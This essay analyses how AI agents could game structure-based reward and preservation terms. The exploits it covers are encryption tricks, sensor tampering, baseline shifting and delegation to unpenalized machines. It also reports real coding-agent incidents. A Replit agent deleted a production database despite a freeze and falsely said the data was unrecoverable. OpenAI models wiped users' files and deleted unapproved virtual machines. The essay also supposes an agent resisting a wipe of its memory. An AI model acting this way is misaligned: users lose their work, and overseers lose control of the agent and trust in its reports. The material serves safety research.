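Eliezer Yudkowsky objected from the audience that the agent could earn far more by building a device that encrypts a simple stream of data and then reveals the key. He later retold the exchange in a talk, *AI Alignment* (2016). Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. The result looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can store only the key and a short decryption program, which earns it a reward of nearly a million bits. The device can then start again with a new key. Yudkowsky argued more broadly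 that people who propose such a reward think of the good ways to score high and don't find the maximum.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits a similar argument to Steve Rayhawk and works out when it applies. A generator turns a secret seed of n bits into 2n random-looking bits. An agent that can't guess the seed has to store all 2n bits, and saves about n when it learns the seed. If there is no penalty for running time, the agent gains nothing from the seed, because it could already have used a short program that tries every seed against the start of the sequence. If the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, the gain is at most about log n. With n = 1,000, the reward is about 1,000 bits for the agent that can't guess the seed, 10 with the logarithmic penalty and 0 with no penalty. Schmidhuber's principle is meant for agents with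 limited computation, so the exploit applies to them in full.

Looks proposes weighting the data, so that compressing books or pictures of faces earns a reward and compressing the generator's output earns none. He admits that this is less elegant. Somebody also has to choose the weights, which brings back the judgement about what matters that the simple formula avoided. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) continues work on the principle by studying how an agent could tell in advance which data hold the potential for more progress. An encrypted stream, for example, would have a lot of potential if its key were about to arrive.

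An agent can game both growth and preservation terms when M is an estimate based on compression. An encrypted library looks like noise, so its estimated structure may be close to zero. An agent with a growth term could repeatedly encrypt and decrypt the library, collecting the whole library's score each time it decrypts. An agent with a preservation term could encrypt the library before the designer records the baseline, then delete the files later without penalty. Exact logical depth, if anyone could compute it, would prevent both tricks as long as M covered the library and the key together.

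### Replacing old structure with denser structure

Counting by object registered a loss when the robot turned a vase into a mosaic, but only because the mosaic counted as a new object. Computers often identify a thing by its location. Suppose M gives a file called "thesis" a score of 10, and an agent overwrites it with a mined block that scores 12. If the term identifies files by name, it treats the block as the same file, and the loss is max(0, 10 − 12) = 0.

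A more robust term would ask how much work it takes to rebuild the old object from what is there now. In the notation of relative depth, it would charge

D(old / now)

instead of M(old) − M(now). This is close to zero if the thesis is still there and about 10 if the agent has overwritten it. Mined blocks don't lower the charge, because they don't help anyone reconstruct the thesis.

The formula barely penalizes the loss of anything that is hard to recover only because it is arbitrary. Relative depth lets the rebuilding program contain whatever information it needs, so the penalty for losing an address book is only the time needed to print it. The designer could add a penalty for the number of missing bits, K(old / now), but that would also heavily penalize deleting a file of random noise.

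### Keeping a copy and destroying the original

An agent can game D(old / now) by keeping a perfect copy of a thing it destroys, since anyone can quickly rebuild the thing from the copy. The archived-humans objection to the proposal about human history relies on this exploit, and the agent that scanned a forest before cutting it down used it too. Vidal and Delahaye point out that sharing information, unlike sharing oil, takes almost no resources.

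If the agent keeps the archive in its own memory, the term may also give it a reason to resist people who want to wipe that memory, because the archive is all that remains of the forest after the agent has cut it down. Leaving the agent's memory out of M doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can write the archive to another disk.

Counting only originals prevents the exploit, but it also counts moving a file to another disk as a loss, because the move copies the file and deletes the original. That loss is harmless because a perfect copy of a file is as good as the original, which isn't true of a forest or a person. The designer has to specify which things a copy can replace, since this can't be determined from M.

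### Altering what the sensors record

All four forms of the term depend on M, which the agent or its designers have to compute from some record of the world. An agent that controls the record doesn't need to make or preserve anything to earn the reward. Buckley and colleagues compute their reward from images alone, because they consider these the most reliable source of information about the environment. A robot with this reward and a camera could hang a poster of a crowded city in front of the lens. Skalse and colleagues cite a similar case in simulation, where a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put itself between the object and the camera, and the model that scored it rewarded it by mistake.

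The designer also has to decide how to score things the robot can't see. If an unseen vase scores zero, the robot loses reward whenever it turns away, so it may spend its time staring at the vase. If the vase keeps its last score, the robot can switch off its camera and smash the vase without penalty.

One fix is to use the agent's own predictions. A robot that swings a hammer in the dark still predicts that the vase will break, so a term based on its beliefs, like Nayebi's penalty on irreversible effects, would lower its reward. This works only if the designer trains the predictions for accuracy and keeps the reward from influencing them. Otherwise the robot gets more reward by learning to predict that the vase will survive.

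Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, and note that a reward could in principle forbid all tampering if the state description included the effects of tampering. For M, that description would have to include the lens, the poster and the stored scores as well as the vase.

### Shifting the reference point

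The reward that Buckley and colleagues used compares the current complexity C with the lowest value the agent has met so far:

r = (C − C_min) / (C_max − C_min)

Under the published formula, an agent can raise r by lowering C_min, though nobody has observed an agent doing this. Suppose C is 60 and C_max is 100.

| Lowest value so far | Reward at C = 60 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 20/60 = 0.33 |
| 20 | 40/80 = 0.50 |
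| 0 | 60/100 = 0.60 |

An agent that destroys everything once and rebuilds it to the same level earns 0.60 a step from then on instead of 0.33. If it earns nothing while rebuilding, this gives a higher return when 0.60 · γᵏ > 0.33, where k is the number of steps without reward. That allows up to 58 steps with γ = 0.99 and up to five with γ = 0.9. Briefly covering the camera could have much the same effect without destroying anything.

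The agents in the experiment had little to gain from lowering C_min, because they started on undeveloped land, where complexity was already at or near its lowest. Buckley and colleagues expected that an agent with their reward would only add complexity, but the formula doesn't guarantee this in a city that is already built. An easy remedy is to set C_min before training, so that the agent's behaviour can't change it.

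A moving baseline can hide slow damage. Suppose a loss term compares each state with the previous one and ignores drops of up to 1 point as measurement noise. An agent can then reduce a vase's score from 10 points to zero in ten steps without penalty. A fixed baseline would register the whole loss.

A fixed baseline has a loophole if M measures each object's depth relative to its surroundings. Two identical books on neighbouring shelves each score about zero, because anyone could copy one from the other. If the designer records these scores at the start, the agent can burn both books, and each loss is max(0, 0 − 0) = 0. A level term with the same measure rewards the agent for burning one book, because the other becomes unique and its score rises to 10. Penalizing the agent by D(old / now), with both books together as the old state, closes the loophole, because nothing left on the shelves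 helps to rebuild either.

Vidal and Delahaye also ask where an object's history begins. A person's history could start with their own birth, their parents' birth, the first life or the beginning of the universe. If the designer sets the starting point with a stored record of what already existed, the agent must not be able to edit that record. Otherwise, the agent could make a finished novel look deeper by deleting its first draft from the record, for example.

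### Loopholes in penalties on lost options

Attainable utility penalties don't reward mined blocks, but agents can game them too. Some loopholes depend on the baseline. For example, an agent might cancel out its own good results or cause damage that only appears later. Lindner and colleagues point out that the designer also has to choose the goals whose value the agent should preserve, and can choose wrongly, as with any other reward.

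A penalty that measures only what the agent itself can achieve has another loophole. The agent can build a second machine that does the task and has no penalty of its own. If the machine leaves the agent as able as before to pursue its auxiliary goals, the agent's penalty stays small however powerful the machine becomes. A structure term counts damage no matter who causes it. If the machine destroys a library, M falls, and under a baseline in which the agent never acted, the agent is penalized. Under a stepwise baseline, it is penalized only if it predicts the damage when it builds the machine, because afterwards the machine acts even if the agent does nothing.

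Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high penalty as a signal for the agent to ask its designer for feedback. This would help with accidents and with conflicts between the task and the penalty, but it wouldn't catch an agent that has found a way to do damage while keeping the penalty low.

### What the slow growth law prevents

The slow growth law is logical depth's best defence against these exploits. A fast process is unlikely to make a deep object from shallow ones, so faking depth takes computation that the agent could have used for its task.

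How much this deters an agent depends on how much computation it has. A data centre with 10,000 processors, each doing 10¹⁰ steps a second, performs nearly 10¹⁹ steps in a day. If M uses a reference computer that runs one step at a time, all of those steps can count towards depth. If the reference computer is parallel, only the running time counts, so a day adds fewer than 10¹⁵ steps.

An estimate of M that relies on known programs would favour the agent's fakes, even if real objects are much deeper than the made-up manuscript and city. If the shortest program for a forest has to simulate billions of years of evolution, a data centre may never produce anything of comparable depth. That would be a strong defence of the measure if M were exact. But nobody has a program that recreates a forest from its history, so any practical estimate has to assign the forest much less depth than it may have.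 For a mined block, the agent can supply the search program and show how long it runs.

The law better supports a term that penalizes the agent based on the work needed to rebuild the old object. An agent that has burned a manuscript can't restore the manuscript's depth by computing something else, and the remaining evidence sets a minimum time for recovering it. Computing power helps only if the agent uses it to bring back what it destroyed, which is what the designer wanted.

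### What trained agents have done

No published experiment seems to show an agent gaming a logical-depth reward, but other added rewards have changed agents' behaviour in ways their designers didn't want. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes two known examples. Agents rewarded for novelty in a video game stayed next to deadly hazards because such moments were rare, a habit called "dancing with skulls". Other agents have abandoned their task for a source of endless novelty, a failure called the noisy-TV problem.

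Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured such changes in small grid worlds where an agent earns a reward only for completing its task. They added one of three intrinsic rewards, which encourage exploration: one for visiting rare states, one for acting unpredictably and one for curiosity. They trained each kind of agent ten times per world and compared the time it spent in each square with the time spent there by an agent without the added reward. Scores range from 0, if both agents spent the same time in each square, to 2, if they had no squares in common. The second figure in each table cell is for a version of the reward meant to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

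| Added reward | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely visited states | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| Unpredictable actions | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

A score of 0.62 means that the agent spent 31% of its time in different places. In the world with four rooms, all three unmodified rewards lowered the agents' average success at the task, probably by distracting them. The rewards helped in the world with a key and a door. Agents without an added reward failed to learn the task there in two of ten runs, while agents rewarded for curiosity or for reaching rarely visited states learned it sooner.

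These scores measure changes in behaviour, which aren't always hacking. Two ordinary agents would also differ somewhat, and several routes can be equally good. The modified rewards brought the agents closer to ordinary behaviour in only five of the twelve comparisons. A preservation term couldn't use this repair anyway, because the term has to change the optimal policy.

According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues (2022) wrote flawed proxy rewards for ordinary tasks in nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the true reward and the proxy rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. An agent that protects vases early in training may therefore behave quite differently after more training with the same structure measure.

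Lindner and colleagues recommend testing rewards with extreme inputs. For a structure measure, a designer could train an agent in simulation to maximise only M and look at what it makes. If the agent fills the simulation with mined blocks, M needs repair. Even if it doesn't, a stronger agent might still find the exploit.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to restrict the agent's possible policies, control how hard it optimises, or use methods that don't maximise a reward. One alternative they list is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of the plans an ordinary agent might follow. Suppose one in a million of those ordinary plans involves mining blocks or covering the camera. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% would choose such a plan at most once in 100,000 picks. If unusually careful plans are equally rare, it is just as unlikely to choose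 one of them.

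## Preservation rewards for software agents

The complex structures that an AI agent can damage when writing software are mostly other people's work, such as source code, documents and databases. Agents have already destroyed some of this work, and OpenAI now rewards its coding models during training for leaving a user's changes alone.

### Two losses

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building a web app with an agent from Replit, which lets people program by describing what they want. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, he had spent nine days having the agent build a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing more. The agent deleted the production database, the live copy the app relied on. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a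 Company's Live Database*, not a strong source, reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

Lemkin told reporters that the agent then produced false reports and made-up user data, and claimed that nobody could recover the database. Replit did recover it. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025), but a language model can produce such an apology whatever caused the deletion.

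The second case involves OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Decoder reported that the model had deleted users' files in a handful of cases where users had given it full access to their computers and turned off the sandbox, which normally confines an agent to one folder. The model tried to overwrite $HOME, a variable that programs use to find a user's personal folder, and deleted the whole folder by mistake. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, also lists entire operational databases among the losses, though part of the entry is machine-written.

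### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

Programmers often edit the same files as their agent while it works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report on one of its coding models, explains that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered such edits. During the model's reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model if it didn't revert them.

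The card gives no formula, but the description fits

reward = task reward + β · (1 if the agent reverts none of the user's edits, otherwise 0)

where β is the size of the bonus. This is a preservation term without a structure measure. It protects whatever the user wrote, whether that is an ingenious algorithm or a misspelt comment. The baseline also includes the user's latest edits. With a starting-state baseline, the agent would have a reason to undo those edits, just as the agent in the simulated restaurant took the sushi off the belt.

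If the bonus really is all or nothing, an agent that has reverted one line loses no further reward by reverting a day's work. An agent could also leave the user's edited function in place but make the program call the agent's own copy instead, so that the edit survives but has no effect. As with other side-effect penalties, an agent can also do well on this term by doing nothing.

OpenAI used the same reward for its next two coding models, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). With the second model, it also added a prompt to its command-line tool so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

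OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) add a harder test in which, after a long session, the agent has to undo its own changes while leaving a simulated user's changes intact. By then, OpenAI had also started training its agents to do this. All the scores below are OpenAI's own, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
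|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the reward. When OpenAI introduced it, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.75, about as much as it had risen between the previous two models, and the new model also differed in other ways. The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with the model that also got the new prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) confirms that OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts to prevent overwriting, so some of the gains may come from the prompts rather than training.

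The harder test showed that the learned caution was narrow. GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions, but worse at both parts of this test. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained on similar situations, did far better at preserving the user's work. GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at undoing its own work, but barely better at preserving the user's. If the scores are shares of test runs, GPT-5.5 still damaged the user's work in 43% of them. The runs were deliberately difficult, so this isn't an estimate of how often it happens in everyday use.

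For GPT-5.6, OpenAI dropped the cautious prompts and trained the models to avoid overwriting without them. It also reported a combined score, which counts a run as a success only if the model finishes a difficult task and overwrites nothing it should have kept. An agent that does nothing therefore can't score well. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, matched GPT-5.5 on the combined score but did slightly worse when measured only on avoiding overwrites.

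### Damage outside the edit test

These scores suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol was about as careful as GPT-5.5, but it was less careful in another of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI took the beginnings of real coding sessions by its own staff, let each model continue them with simulated tools, and had a monitor grade the last turn from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol reached grade 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent when it reasons for a long time.

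In one session at OpenAI, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone.

The simulated user in training doesn't cover this case, because nobody was editing the same files. It doesn't cover the wiped home folders either. Those deletions were accidents, so the model presumably didn't predict them, and a penalty based on its own predictions would have been close to zero. A sandbox works whether or not the model predicts the damage. By default, Codex can edit files only in the folder it is working on, so files inside that folder are still unprotected.

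According to 0dev, a site with short technical summaries, OpenAI responded to the file deletions by telling Codex not to reuse system variables, strengthening the automatic checks on risky deletion commands, and adding more safety training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader test of side effects. Agents work in realistic office applications, such as email, web browsers and project-management tools. The instructions are ambiguous and some files or records look alike, but every task has a safe solution. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user. The table gives some of the failure rates.

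| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The instruction to ask was enough to eliminate Sol's destructive actions in this test. That fits the earlier calculation in which a protective rule is much easier to justify if the agent can ask a person about exceptions. The policy didn't reduce service disruptions, perhaps because an agent that doesn't expect to interrupt a service sees no reason to ask. But these rates are so low that the differences could be due to chance.

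Astra avoided destructive actions even without the policy. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about 53% fewer flags at grade 3 or above than Sol. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in a related set of tests doesn't prove that a model will follow every restriction elsewhere.

### Ownership instead of complexity

OpenAI's reward determines what to protect by who made it, while the general proposals in earlier sections use how complex it is or which options depend on it. The difference matters a lot for Lemkin's database, because a list of business contacts is arbitrary information, like the address book in the previous section, and a depth penalty would have left out most of the loss.

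A penalty based on the total number of records would have let the agent offset the deletion by adding made-up users. A rule based on instructions is much simpler to apply here. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, so every change was a violation, however little structure it destroyed.

The same is true of the virtual machines. The three that the user named and the three that Sol chose may have contained very similar files. No measure of their contents could have shown which ones Sol was allowed to delete, because that depended on what the user had said.

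Ownership can be hard to determine, though. Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, records an author for each change that somebody commits (saves to the project's history). Uncommitted changes have no recorded author, and because an agent often works under the user's own account, the computer may list the same owner for the agent's work and the user's. The agent then has to remember which changes are its own, an ability that the test with the long sessions measures.

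Some data also has no owner who could object. Suppose an agent is tidying a company's server and finds the research archive of an employee who left ten years ago. Nobody is editing it and no instruction mentions it. A structure measure could give the agent a reason to ask somebody before deleting the archive, even if it is too crude a basis for deciding what should happen to it.

### What backups change

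A broken vase stays broken, but people can often restore a deleted file. The penalty should therefore depend on what restoring it would involve. If an agent deletes something that has a backup, the expected loss in hours of work is roughly

R + (1 − p) · W

R is the time to restore the backup, including any interruption, p is the probability that the backup works, and W is the time to redo the work if it doesn't. For example, a database might take 4 hours to restore and 100 hours to rebuild.

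| Backup | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Tested, works 99% of the time | 4 + 0.01 × 100 = 5 hours |
| Untested, works 70% of the time | 4 + 0.3 × 100 = 34 hours |
| None | 100 hours |

This penalty gives an agent a good reason to make a backup and test it before deleting anything. Keeping a copy and destroying the original was an exploit in the forest case, but with files it is usually what the user wants. But a hidden backup defeats the purpose when a customer has asked a company to erase personal data, and copying confidential records to an unprotected folder could expose them.

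The agent also needs accurate information about what it can restore. Replit's agent claimed the deletion was permanent, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an agent that wrongly believes it has a working backup will delete things freely. Someone other than the agent should therefore test the backups.

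A rollback can also destroy work. According to the documentation, Replit's rollback discards everything done after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. If somebody has worked for six hours since the last checkpoint, those six hours belong in R. A reachability penalty based on the earlier state being one step away would leave them out, unless it also included whether the agent can return to the current state.

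### Cleaning up a repository

OpenAI warns in its cards that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run dangerous commands. For example, `git clean -xfd` deletes every file that Git isn't tracking, including files it has been told to ignore, and `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes to tracked files. Neither command deletes committed work.

In this example, which uses made-up figures, a programmer asks an agent to clean up a repository (a folder of code with its history), and the agent deletes six things. The compressed size lost is how much a deletion reduces the compressed size of the current files, packed together without the history. The compressor can recognise long repeated passages.

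| What the agent deletes | Lines | Compressed size lost | Can anyone restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that the build program generates | 40,000 | 300 KB | Yes, by running the program again |
| A log of random test values | 10,000 | 200 KB | No |
| A second copy of a code folder | 5,000 | 0.1 KB | Yes, from the first copy |
| An old module that is in Git's history | 3,000 | 30 KB | Yes, from the history |
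| A colleague's uncommitted bug fix | 60 | 1 KB | No |
| The only key to an encrypted archive | 1 | 0.03 KB | No |

Only the last two deletions do serious harm, and they account for about 0.1% of the deleted lines and 0.2% of the compressed size. The colleague may have spent three days looking for the bug, but the size of the fix doesn't reflect that effort. The key is a short random string, so it has almost no structure of its own, but the archive is useless without it.

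A designer could use each measure to decide when the agent must ask for permission.

| The agent must ask before deleting | Questions | Harmful deletions it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 lines | 4 | 0 of 2 |
| More than 10 KB of compressed size | 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Anything that nobody can restore | 3 | 2 of 2 |

Compressed size is a slightly better measure than the number of lines because it ignores the duplicate folder. But it gives the random log a high score and misses both things people would want back. Lower limits wouldn't help much, because under either rule, a limit low enough to catch the key would make the agent ask about all six deletions.

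The rule about restoring leads to one unnecessary question, about the log, because it doesn't account for the fact that nobody wants those values again. It can also fail to account for damage that occurs before anyone restores the file. If a program that pays salaries every night still uses the old module, removing the module will make that night's payments fail, even though a programmer could restore it in a minute. The company would need to test its programs without the module to discover this beforehand.

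The order of checks and deletions matters. If the agent checks two copies of a code folder before deleting either, each seems safe to delete because the other exists, and deleting both may lose code that nobody had committed. The agent has to check again after every deletion, or check what the whole plan would leave at the end.

A strict ownership rule would protect all six items, because the agent made none of them, but it would also stop the agent from cleaning up anything. The programmer's instruction clearly covers the generated files and probably the duplicate folder. It's much less likely to cover a colleague's unfinished work. An agent could combine the two rules by deleting only items that the instruction covers and someone can restore, and asking about the rest. It would still ask about the log, the bug fix and the key. It could avoid those questions by moving the three files to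 a separate folder for a month instead of deleting them, provided the folder protects the key as well as the old location did and the colleague knows where to look.
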